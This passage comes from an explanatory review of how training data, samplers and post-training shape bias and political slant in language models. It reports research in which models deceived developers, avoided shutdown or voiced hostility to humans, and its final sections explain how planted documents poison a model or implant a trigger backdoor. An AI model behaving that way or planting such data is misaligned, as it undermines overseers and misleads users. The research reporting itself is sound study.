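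False alarms are harder to allow for. At least 93 per cent of the documents in every dataset were labelled neutral, so even a low error rate could produce many false labels. If 1 per cent of Dolma 3's neutral documents were wrongly labelled "left", they would make up about a quarter of its left-leaning total. The classifier's scores on the news test imply that it wrongly labelled about 140 articles left and 120 right. Errors split that evenly would pull the ratio between left- and right-leaning documents towards 1 and hide part of the skew, but the classifier may make different errors on ordinary web pages. The labels also follow American party politics, since the classifier's instructions equate the left with Democratic views and the right with Republican ones.

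A cruder check, which classified news articles by their outlet, also found a left-leaning skew. Documents from left-leaning outlets made up 1.09 per cent of Dolma 3, and documents from right-leaning outlets 0.20 per cent. The researchers took their list of 94 outlets from the most visited American news sites, and 74 of the 94 counted as left-leaning. Part of the skew may therefore come from who publishes a lot of news online.

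### From documents to stances

Ceron and colleagues next asked whether the models took the same positions as their data on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. To measure the data's positions, they had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether each document supported or opposed a policy. A dataset's stance is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the total of both. For example, RefinedWeb had 839 documents in favour of expanded environmental protection and 217 against, a stance of 0.59.

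To test the models, the researchers used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement is that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that small changes in the format of a question can substantially shift a model's apparent politics. To average out such effects, the team worded each statement six ways, combined each wording with 12 instructions, and sampled 30 answers to every combination. This gave 2,160 answers per statement and a stance between −1 and 1 for each issue.

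The models mostly supported a larger welfare state, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society, and opposed free-market economics, budget cuts and limits on migration. The documents leaned the same way. Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset, the average correlation between the model's stances and the dataset's was 0.88. Six correlations ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. The seventh, for Pythia and The Pile, was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers. The base version of Olmo 3 already showed the pattern, so post-training cannot be its only source, although developers can also add slant at that stage.

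Each correlation is calculated from only eight points, so the estimates are imprecise. For Falcon2 and RefinedWeb, the correlation is 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairings involve versions of the same model, Olmo 3, so they are not seven independent tests.

Correlation is also unaffected by scale. A model whose stances were all half as strong as those in its data, or all twice as strong, would still have a correlation of 1. The result therefore cannot show that a model reproduces the proportions in its corpus. Agreement about direction alone is enough for a high correlation. By Ceron and colleagues' published counts, RefinedWeb leans in favour of four of the policies and against the other four. A model that supported the first four and opposed the others, all with equal strength, would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly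 higher than Falcon2's. Yet it would have learned nothing about how much more one-sided the corpus is on the environment than on foreign policy.

The correlations also cannot tie a model to its own corpus. The stances in the four pretraining and midtraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model might match a corpus it was not trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative and not causal. Their study makes it much more plausible that political slant starts in the corpus, and shows that models usually slant the same way as their data. Testing whether a different corpus would have produced different politics requires training a model on one.

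### Changing the data

The most drastic change to training data is to replace all of it. Several groups have recently trained models entirely on old text, which *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) calls "vintage" language models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text written before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with a hostile stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. That phrase makes such text more likely, but a larger model given a neutral opening wrote a birth notice. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a model of classical Chinese reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

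These vivid examples are weak evidence of cause, because vintage models often differ from modern ones in size, language and text quality as well as in period. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, allows a fairer comparison because talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers a modern twin with the same architecture and amount of training computation. However, some later text seems to have slipped into Talkie's corpus, since Luo and colleagues note that the model can name the US president of 1936. Old text is also not a representative sample of old opinion, because surviving documents over-represent people who could write and had ties to institutions, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out.

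Other researchers have changed one feature of a corpus and left the rest unchanged. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) did this in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, using small models trained on about 100 million words of text that included children's books, subtitles and transcribed speech. Male terms made up 2.07 per cent of the corpus and female terms 1.03 per cent. They measured bias by how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that reversed the stereotype, so a model with no preference would score 50 per cent.

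In one experiment, researchers balanced the corpus by adding a copy of every sentence that contained a gendered term, with the gender switched. This made the corpus about 59 per cent larger, so any effect could have come from repetition. To check, they trained another model on the original corpus plus copies of the same number of randomly chosen sentences. The balanced corpus clearly reduced bias, while the random copies reduced it only a little. Four training runs on the balanced corpus, each from a different random starting point, gave consistent results.

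In another experiment, the researchers removed the 3.39 per cent of sentences that classifiers had marked as toxic or hateful. Bias fell significantly, and removing an equal number of harmless sentences did not have the same effect. The researchers also had a Llama model rewrite the toxic sentences politely, which lowered bias surprisingly little. They suggest the rewriting may have brought Llama's own biases into the corpus.

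These experiments show causation because they changed only the corpus. Their main weakness is that the models are tiny by current standards. The models also learn to fill in missing words instead of continuing a text, and the tests cover stereotypes in English sentences, not behaviour in conversation. Trhlik and colleagues also found that, among 25 existing models of various kinds, those with a better command of language tended to be more biased. This fits the argument from the loss, since a model that predicts text better should also have learned more of the associations in that text. However, weak models may simply not know the words well enough to show a preference.

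In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) worked at a larger scale, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying how the corpus depicted AI systems. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them "misaligned", such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown.

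The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the model trained on filtered text, 9 per cent for the one with added good examples and 51 per cent for the one with added bad examples. The good examples also lowered the rate from 40 to 6 per cent on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. The bad examples had no effect on those questions.

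About the same amount of added text lowered the rate by 36 points in one case and raised it by 6 in the other. Random choice could explain the 6-point rise but not the 36-point fall. Choosing at random between two options gives a rate of 50 per cent, so the added bad examples may have left the model with no preference instead of a preference for misbehaviour.

Neither experiment measured a slant towards a party or a product, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured preferences between companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models on web text in which between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent of tokens came from passages favouring one company in a pair, and the models shifted towards that company. These passages were planted, but the training objective is the same when a slant in the text is accidental.

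There is less evidence that training data causes a model's leanings in party politics. Ceron and colleagues leave to future work how far changing the data would change a model's stances. One reason may be the amount of computing required. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100s, Nvidia processors built for AI. Training an existing model further takes less. In 2023 Feng and colleagues found that political biases in pretraining corpora carried over into a model's performance of later tasks, according to the review in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*. Further pretraining on Chinese state news provides another test, though a government helped produce that text.

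*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) examined a questionnaire that researchers often use to measure models' political leanings. Fine-tuning changed the models' scores, but whether the fine-tuning data were political made no particular difference. This counts against the idea that a model simply takes on the politics of the text it is trained on. However, rephrasing the prompts also changed the scores, so the questionnaire may be too unstable to detect a real effect. Fine-tuning a finished model is also a much weaker intervention than changing its whole training corpus.

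### How much of the mirror premise survives

There is good evidence that a model's behaviour depends on its training data. When researchers changed the corpus, models' stereotypes, choices in AI scenarios and preferences between companies changed too. Training data probably also affects models' party-political leanings, but the evidence for this is mostly correlational.

The evidence that a model reproduces the proportions in its data is much weaker. The training objective does pull a base model towards those proportions, one context at a time. But testing the claim would require comparing a model's probabilities with counts from its own corpus, as in the nurse example, and none of these studies did that. Caliskan and colleagues compared vectors with human responses and labour statistics, Guilbeault and colleagues compared media and models with the census, and Ceron and colleagues used a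 correlation that ignores scale. Tice and colleagues' results also suggest that a text's share of the whole corpus does not predict its effect well. A developer who learns that about 64 per cent of the politically slanted documents in Dolma 3 lean left can reasonably guess which way a model trained on it will lean, but not how strongly.

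## Where a model departs from the data it was trained on

Researchers who compare counts from a dataset with counts from a model's output have mostly studied gender and occupation, which are fairly easy to count. The two counts often differ, partly for a reason unrelated to what the model learned.

### Choosing the likeliest word

A model's output can be more skewed than its training data even when the model has learned the proportions in that data exactly. In the earlier example of a corpus in which "she" follows "nurse" nine times out of ten, a perfectly trained model gives "she" a probability of 0.9. A separate piece of software, the sampler, then uses the model's probabilities to choose a word. If it draws at random in proportion to them, about 90 per cent of the nurses in the model's stories will be women. If it always takes the most likely word, which engineers call greedy decoding,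 every nurse will be a woman.

Developers can also choose something in between by setting a temperature, *T*, which raises the odds of one word against another to the power 1/*T*. A temperature of 1 leaves the odds of "she" at 9 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 makes them 81 to 1, which raises the share of women from 90 to 98.8 per cent.

Always picking the most likely answer is often sensible. If 90 per cent of the pronouns in a set of texts are "she", a program that always guesses "she" will be right 90 per cent of the time, while one that guesses "she" at random nine times out of ten will be right only 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Programs that label pictures or sort applications usually have to give one answer, so judging them by accuracy alone favours those that exaggerate the imbalances in their data.

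### Bias amplification

Researchers call this kind of exaggeration bias amplification. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which examines automated scoring of work by students who are learning English, defines it as a disparity between groups that is larger in a model's predictions than in its training data. The measure is a subtraction:

BiasAmp = Δ(model) − Δ(data)

Each Δ is the gap between the groups, such as the difference in how often their work gets a high score. If human markers gave high scores to 40 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other, the gap would be 10 points. If the program gave them to 42 and 25 per cent, the gap would be 17 points, an amplification of 7. A negative result would mean the program had narrowed the gap.

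*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) gives the best-known early example of a model exaggerating a bias in its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained a program to identify the activity in a photograph and who was doing it. Men were the cooks in 33 per cent of the training pictures of cooking, and women in the rest. In new pictures of cooking, the program labelled the cook as a man only 16 per cent of the time. The gap between women and men had doubled, from 34 percentage points to 68. Because the program scored the activity and the person together, cooking counted as evidence that the cook was a woman, and this could decide the label when the person was hard to see.

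Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. Amplification tended to be greater where the data were already lopsided, averaging 7.2 points for activities in which one gender made up more than 70 per cent of the people. But there were exceptions, such as serving, where the share of men fell from 40 per cent in the training pictures to 12 per cent in the predictions. Zhao and colleagues also studied objects, using a second collection of pictures. About two thirds of the objects showed amplification, and the average was 3.6 points.

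### Comparing like with like

Amplification is puzzling in a model that generates pictures or text by sampling, because such a model does not have to give a single best answer. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for an explanation in Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned pictures from the web. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with training pictures whose captions named the same occupation. On average, the generated images were 12.57 percentage points further from an even split between men and women than the training pictures were.

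The comparison was unfair, however, because captions often state a person's gender and the prompts did not. Caption writers are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions gave a gender for 68 per cent of the female mechanics in the training pictures but only 30 per cent of the male ones. Women made up 25 per cent of the engineers in the training pictures, but 40 per cent where the caption gave a gender and 10 per cent where it did not. Stable Diffusion drew women in 10 per cent of its pictures of engineers, the same share as in the training pictures whose captions, like the prompts, gave no gender.

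Seshadri and colleagues then repeated the measurement with closer and closer matches between captions and prompts:

| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

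The last figure slightly understates the amplification, because many of the captions state a gender and the model nearly always drew the gender it was given. Among captions that did not state one, amplification was 2.05 points. The amplification that remained after the closest matching of ordinary prompts, 4.35 points on average, also varied by prompt, and for two of the four prompts it was unlikely to be due to chance. The averages exclude occupations whose gender skew changed direction between the training data and the generated images.

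Seshadri and colleagues' result supports a weaker version of the claim that models reproduce the proportions in their training data. Stable Diffusion came close to the proportions within each context, but a training set contains many contexts and users' requests resemble only some of them. Women made up a quarter of the engineers in the data, but they appear in only a tenth of the pictures when someone asks for an engineer. The user still sees an exaggerated imbalance, even if the training procedure did not cause most of the exaggeration.

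Something similar may happen with text. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the first Olmo model with its training corpus, Dolma, an earlier version of the corpus behind Olmo 3. The researchers searched Dolma for sentences that contained both an occupation and a gendered word, and had versions of the model write more than 3 million long-form responses about the same 220 occupations. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones in the corpus. The base model followed these proportions closely, but women were slightly rarer in its texts than in the corpus. Some of this small difference may have the same cause as in Stable Diffusion, because the prompts did not mention gender, while a sentence in the corpus may contain a phrase such as "female engineer".

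Recent work suggests that a model's design also affects how closely its output matches its training data. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), researchers trained image generators on a collection of celebrity faces, 58 per cent of them women. The basic model's output came close to that proportion, but models with more layers exaggerated the imbalance. Making the basic model larger without adding layers had little effect, so the number of parameters did not seem to be the cause. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) reports that amplification in image classifiers also varied with the amount of training data, first rising as the training set shrank, then falling when the set became very small.

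### Same model, different sampler

The sampler can change the proportions in a model's output more than training does. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. Its sampler chooses which blanks to fill first as well as which words to put in them. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, studied this in LLaDA, an open diffusion language model. When asked for a story about a manager, the model assigned a 66 per cent probability to a female protagonist, but only 21 per cent of the stories generated with the default sampler had one.

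Two effects combine to produce such results. At each step, the default sampler draws a word for every blank and keeps the words the model gave the highest probability, so it is more likely to discard a pronoun when it has drawn the less probable one. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more probable pronoun by about 2.3, which would reduce the other pronoun's share from 40 per cent to 22 per cent.

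That effect alone would have produced more female managers. But before the sampler reaches the first pronoun, it also fills in the words it can place most confidently, and those tend to suggest a man. This skew towards men was stronger when the sampler worked faster by filling several blanks at once. For prompts on which the model itself was roughly balanced between men and women, 55 per cent of protagonists were men when the sampler filled one blank at a time, and 80 per cent when it filled four.

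Ordinary language models do not have this problem, because sampling from them at a temperature of 1 follows their probabilities exactly. For one such model, Qwen2.5-7B, switching to greedy decoding raised the overall share of female protagonists only from 78.6 to 81.7 per cent. The change is bigger for individual prompts, because greedy decoding always returns the same story for the same prompt. A user who asks for ten stories about a carpenter will get the same protagonist each time.

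Image generators are also sensitive to these choices. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that changing the sampler or its settings can increase or reduce bias without retraining. Because the bias changes while the data and the trained parameters stay the same, such experiments are strong evidence that not all of a model's bias comes from its data.

### Groups with few examples

A model can also treat a group badly when every example of that group in its data is correct. One reason is ordinary sampling error. Suppose that 90 per cent of borrowers in each of two groups repay their loans, and a bank estimates each group's rate from *n* accurate records. The typical error of the estimate is:

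√(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*)

If the true rate of an outcome in a group is 10%, the standard error of a rate estimated from a random sample of 10,000 records is 0.3 percentage points. With ten records it is 9.5 percentage points. The estimate for a group with few records is not systematically too high or too low, but it is much more likely to be far from the true rate.

A different problem arises when one model has to serve both groups. Training lowers the average loss over all examples, so a group that supplies 3 per cent of the examples has little influence on the result. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, illustrate this with a model that has a single parameter, *x*. The majority's loss is lowest when *x* is 0, and the minority's when *x* is some other number, *c*. If δ is the weight of the minority relative to the majority, the total loss is:

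*L*(*x*) = *x*²/2 + δ(*x* − *c*)²/2

Setting the slope to zero gives *x* = δ*c*/(1 + δ). When δ is 0.03, *x* is about 0.029*c*, so the model moves only about 3 per cent of the way from the majority's best value towards the minority's. The model fits the minority badly even though the minority's examples are all accurate and the model learned from all of them.

A model with more parameters can avoid this compromise by learning a separate pattern for the minority, but that takes longer. Bachoc and colleagues show mathematically that when a minority is small enough, almost any adjustment that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss. Training therefore tends to fit the majority first. After that, the remaining adjustments are tiny, so the model improves slowly on the minority.

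In one study, researchers trained a program on American census records to predict whether a person had a high income. Women with high incomes made up about 3 per cent of the training data. After the program reached 90 per cent accuracy overall, it needed additional training equal to 416 per cent of what it had already received before it was 90 per cent accurate on these women. Overall accuracy can hide this problem, because a program can be 97 per cent accurate and still be wrong about every member of a group that size. A program that has learned only that women tend to earn less will wrongly predict that these women do not have high incomes.

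The delay depends on more than scarcity. In a collection of satellite images, bluish pictures also made up about 3 per cent of the data, but the model needed only 45 per cent more training to learn them. The high-earning women may have been harder to learn because they went against the pattern among other women.

Larger networks needed less extra training to learn a rare category. When the researchers removed 99 per cent of the pictures in one category of a standard image collection, the smallest network, with about half a million parameters, needed 450 per cent more training to reach 90 per cent accuracy on that category. The largest, with 42 million parameters, needed 145 per cent more. Language models are far larger, but pretraining usually goes through most of a corpus only once or a few times, so they may not get the extra training. These figures are for accuracy on the training examples,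 and a network that has learned a few rare examples may still do badly on new ones.

Scarce data can also lead a model to amplify bias. According to *BRIDGE the Gap*, automated scoring can widen the gap between English learners and other students when the training data contain too few examples of the learners' work. More examples of the same kind would help here, though they would not help with most skews that arise when people choose what to measure or filter.

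### Narrow examples with broad effects

Models are useful because they can apply what they have learned to situations outside their training data. The same ability can also produce behaviour that nobody would predict by counting the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, all of them programming requests answered with insecure code. The answers did not mention the security flaws.

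On a selected set of unrelated questions, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The same code did not have this effect when the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The broad change therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's conduct, not just on the insecure code. One possible explanation is that a general shift towards harmful behaviour fits the examples about as well as a specific habit of writing insecure code, and training can find the general shift more easily.

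Emergent misalignment is consistent with the claim that behaviour depends on data, since the fine-tuning examples caused it. But a substantial share of the model's answers contained hostile remarks about humans even though the fine-tuning data contained none, so the model was not matching how often such remarks appeared in that data. The pretraining corpus presumably contained plenty of hostile text, including fiction about hostile machines, and fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to draw on it.

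Language models tend to prefer text written by language models to text written by people, which may be another example of a bias that is absent from the data. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models are unlikely to have learned this preference from their training data. This is plausible, but it is an inference rather than a test of the data. The paper also argues that models amplify bias instead of mirroring it, and that studies typically find larger effects in models than in their data. Seshadri and colleagues' work is a reason to check how each of those studies compared the two.

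### What post-training does to proportions

Supervised fine-tuning pulls a model towards the frequencies in its examples, just as pretraining does. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning aim for high scores instead. In a common version, the developer rewards each output *x* with a score *r*(*x*), and penalises the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities, *p*(*x*). If β sets the strength of the penalty, the best new probabilities, *q*(*x*), are proportional to:

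*p*(*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*)/β)

Suppose the model starts with a 90 per cent probability of "she" after "nurse". If both pronouns receive the same reward, that probability stays the same. If the reward for "she" is higher by β, the odds of "she" rise from 9 to 1 to about 24 to 1, a probability of 96 per cent. If the reward for "he" is higher by β, the probability of "she" falls to 77 per cent. So this stage can exaggerate, reduce or reverse an imbalance, depending on the rewards.

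This can happen even if the people who rate answers don't care about gender, because they may prefer text that sounds familiar. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists this preference among the proposed causes of a loss of variety in post-trained models. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that post-training often concentrates probability on a narrow set of preferred responses.

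This loss of variety can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that post-trained models asked to choose at random between equally likely options gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls. In some cases the favoured option led by more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one, so raising the temperature within the permitted range could not restore the balance. Comparison with base models suggested that post-training was the cause. *Sample What You Say* adds that the problem gets worse at every stage of post-training, even though the same models can describe the correct distribution. A chatbot might therefore correctly state that a tenth of nurses are men and still make every nurse in its stories a woman.

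Post-training can also change which group a model favours. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying their gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times as high after preference tuning and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning. If half of the workers in the base model's stories had been women, the share after reinforcement learning would be 76 per cent.

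The fine-tuning data contained no obvious cause. Female words were only 7.7 per cent more common than male words, and where the data mentioned the 15 occupations, the workers were mostly men. But Gadhia and colleagues did not run these counts on the data from the two later stages. They also had to use different prompts for the base model, which cannot follow instructions, so the change in prompt may explain some of the first and largest jump. All three later versions received the same prompt, and the differences between them were smaller and less certain.

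The ranking of occupations changed much less than the overall share of women. Carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely. Thaler and colleagues found the same pattern in the first Olmo model, where post-training increased the number of women but left the stereotypes in place. A developer who checked only the total number of women could easily overestimate how much the bias had fallen.

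In Thaler and colleagues' tests, the base model wrote about women less often than their share of the American workforce would suggest, while Gadhia and colleagues' base model generally wrote about them more often. The two studies used different corpora and different prompts, so it is hard to tell which caused the difference.

### Seven base models and their chat versions

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) makes the strongest claim for post-training as a source of slant. It compared the base and chat versions of seven open models, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If slant between countries came from pretraining, the base models should already have shown it.

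Bladon and Bent invented 79 short incidents for the test. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters the airspace of country B, which shoots it down and kills the crew. Country A blames a navigation error, but country B says the incursion was deliberate. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent ran the scenarios with 28 pairs of countries in English, French and Chinese. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names so that a habit of siding with the defender or picking the first answer would not be mistaken for a preference for a country.

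They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should name China when asked which country acted more justifiably, and the other country when asked which acted less justifiably. The main results use only the 31 scenarios in which the answers reversed this way for at least 70 per cent of model-language combinations.

The score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the model chooses China over another country, averaged across scenarios and countries. Zero is neutral, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, too close to zero to distinguish from neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1.

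The table gives the English results for all seven chat models. The last column shows the results when the models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering.

| Model | Developer | Shift from base to chat | Chat score | Chat score after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI, France | Away from China | −2.77 | −3.27 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | Meta, US | Away from China | −0.96 | −0.52 |
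| Gemma 4 8B | Google, US | Away from China | −1.01 | −4.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba, China | Towards China | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu AI, China | Towards China | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan, China | Towards China | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI, China | Away from China | −0.72 | −0.38 |

Six of the seven models moved towards their maker's side, if a move away from China counts as a move towards the West. This could be due to chance. If each model were equally likely to move either way, at least six of the seven would move towards their maker's side in 8 of the 128 possible outcomes. Doubling that to allow for an equally strong pattern in the opposite direction gives a *p*-value of 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives 0.032, but with only seven models neither result is reliable. Qwen was the only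 model that ended up clearly favouring China.

The language of the prompt affected some models' scores. Mistral, the French model, scored −1.46 on favouring France when prompted in English and +0.45 when prompted in French. Prompts in Chinese moved five of the seven chat models towards China, but Qwen moved the other way, to +1.92. The base models also moved towards China, and the difference between base and chat models was not significant.

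Qwen's slant kept the same direction when the question was phrased differently, which makes it harder to dismiss as a quirk of wording. It was about as strong in scenarios about borders and trade as in those about sovereignty and technology. Among eight invented countries, Qwen most favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong and least favoured the English-sounding Bretherland, so memorised facts about China's conduct cannot explain all of the slant. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible cut its score on the main question by more than half but did not remove the slant.

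An ordinary user might see much less of this bias. After reasoning, Qwen's score fell to +0.84, and its final answers favoured China and its opponents almost equally often. The split was nearly even partly because Qwen tended to answer B whichever country B was, so when the researchers swapped the names, those answers favoured each side equally. A user who described an incident only once could still get an answer that depended on the order of the countries.

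The neutral scores of the base models are harder to interpret. A neutral score may mean that the model has no preference, or that a multiple-choice question does not reveal the preference it has, and Bladon and Bent say they cannot rule out latent preferences. The test barely worked for Mistral, whose base version gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04 per cent. GLM's base version already scored −1.47, and may have learned from instruction data before its release. Qwen's base version gave nearly all of its probability to the two answers and was still close to neutral, so it provides the best evidence that post-training introduced a slant.

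The tests cover only small models and omit some topics on which Chinese developers' models might differ most, such as Taiwan and Xinjiang. The researchers also used a language model, Claude, to translate the scenarios, which could have affected the comparisons between languages.

### Where political slant enters

Ceron and colleagues' findings seem to point the other way, since the base version of Olmo 3 already had much the same political stances as its later versions. The difference in topic may explain part of the disagreement. Ceron and colleagues asked about policies on issues like welfare spending and immigration, and a web corpus contains many arguments on both sides. Bladon and Bent asked about invented incidents in which the countries were interchangeable. A corpus may contain plenty of opinions about what China has done and still do little to make a model favour China in an invented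 dispute.

The methods also differed. Ceron and colleagues averaged many sampled answers to each statement, while Bladon and Bent read the probabilities of two permitted answers. How a question is asked can change the result. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), researchers showed models pictures of people whose gender was unclear. Most of the models used neutral terms when describing what the person was doing. When forced to guess the gender, four models called hairdressers men 88 to 97 per cent of the time, although 92 per cent of American hairdressers are women. Testing only with open descriptions would have missed this slant, and testing only with forced guesses would have overstated how often it appears in ordinary use.

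The two teams also tested different models, so these explanations can't be separated from differences between developers. Olmo 3 would be a good model to test first, because its developers have released a version from each stage of training. Running Bladon and Bent's scenarios on every version would show whether a preference between countries is already present after pretraining, as policy stances are, or appears only later. Supervised fine-tuning may be worth examining closely. Gadhia and colleagues cite research by Bhatia and colleagues (2026) in which that stage caused most of the change in the values a model expressed, and preference tuning added comparatively little.

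On current evidence, pretraining can give a model a leaning on subjects that people argue about at length, and post-training can strengthen that leaning or introduce a preference that was barely detectable before. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* is therefore too strong a title, even for the results on Qwen. Post-training also consists largely of data that people have written, selected or rated. Ceron and colleagues report that Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples were significantly more one-sided than the pretraining corpora on five of eight policy issues.

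Whether slant from post-training counts against the mirror premise depends on what "its data" includes. If the phrase means only the web text used in pretraining, Qwen's preference for China probably did not come from its data. If it means everything used in training, the preference may well have come from its data, specifically from examples and ratings that were chosen to produce a certain kind of assistant and so reflect the developer's aims more than the world.

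Those aims may not have included favouring China. Training a model to be helpful or to refuse certain requests can change its preferences between countries as a side effect, and Bladon and Bent cannot tell from their measurements whether this happened or the developers had a deliberate policy. They also cannot identify which step of post-training was responsible, because the developers disclose too little about it.

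## How planted data changes a model and how much of it is needed

Developers can deliberately give a model a preference through their choices in post-training. Outsiders can also try, by getting their own text into the training data. The training procedure treats that text like any other, because the loss it minimises does not depend on who wrote a passage or why.

Planted text's share of the training text relevant to a question matters more than its share of the whole corpus. Researchers usually report its share of the corpus, which can be tiny in successful experiments, but most of a corpus has no bearing on any particular question. A model learns how to compare two aircraft makers mainly from text about aircraft makers, and it would learn little about them from a million extra recipes.

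### The share of the evidence

An invented example shows how different the two shares can be. Assume that a model exactly matches the frequencies in its data, which is what the cross-entropy loss pushes it towards. Suppose people have compared two products in *n* passages, half of them favouring product A, and someone plants *m* more passages that all favour A. The model will then favour A with a probability of:

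(*n*/2 + *m*) / (*n* + *m*)

This equals 0.75 when *m* = *n*, so moving the model from 50 to 75 per cent takes as many planted comparisons as people have written. For example, it takes 100 planted comparisons if people have written 100, and 10,000 if they have written 10,000.

| Natural comparisons, evenly split | Planted texts needed to reach 75% | Result of planting 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 51.2% |
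| 1,000 | 1,000 | 60.0% |
| 100 | 100 | 85.7% |
| 0 (a trigger nobody else uses) | Any number | 100% |

The formula does not include the size of the corpus, but size can affect how many planted texts an attacker needs. A crawl twice as large will contain about twice as many natural comparisons of two popular products, so an attacker would need about twice as many planted ones. But if the planted texts all contain a trigger that nobody else uses, they are the only evidence about what follows it, however large the corpus is.

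The last row also shows a weakness of the example. A single planted text would not teach a large model a new habit, because each adjustment to the parameters is slight. The frequencies describe the result of training for long enough, but only experiments can show how many examples that takes.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if the most efficient way to train a classifier needs *n* clean examples to get an answer right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*. At that level, a random draw of *n* examples would contain one poisoned example on average.

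Wang and colleagues put this forward as a conjecture and prove it for a few simple tasks. In one of them, the inputs have nothing in common, so the model has to memorise the right label for each. With 1,000 possible inputs and a million training examples, each input appears in about 1,000 examples. To ruin the prediction for one input, an attacker has to change on the order of 1,000 examples, or 0.1 per cent of the training set. The other 999,000 examples don't prevent this, because they contain no information about that input.

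### A trigger nobody else uses

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on rare triggers. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, some of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models among these learned from much more clean text. The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus, which were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

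They measured success by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token. Less predictable text has higher perplexity. A rise of more than 50 when the trigger was present meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

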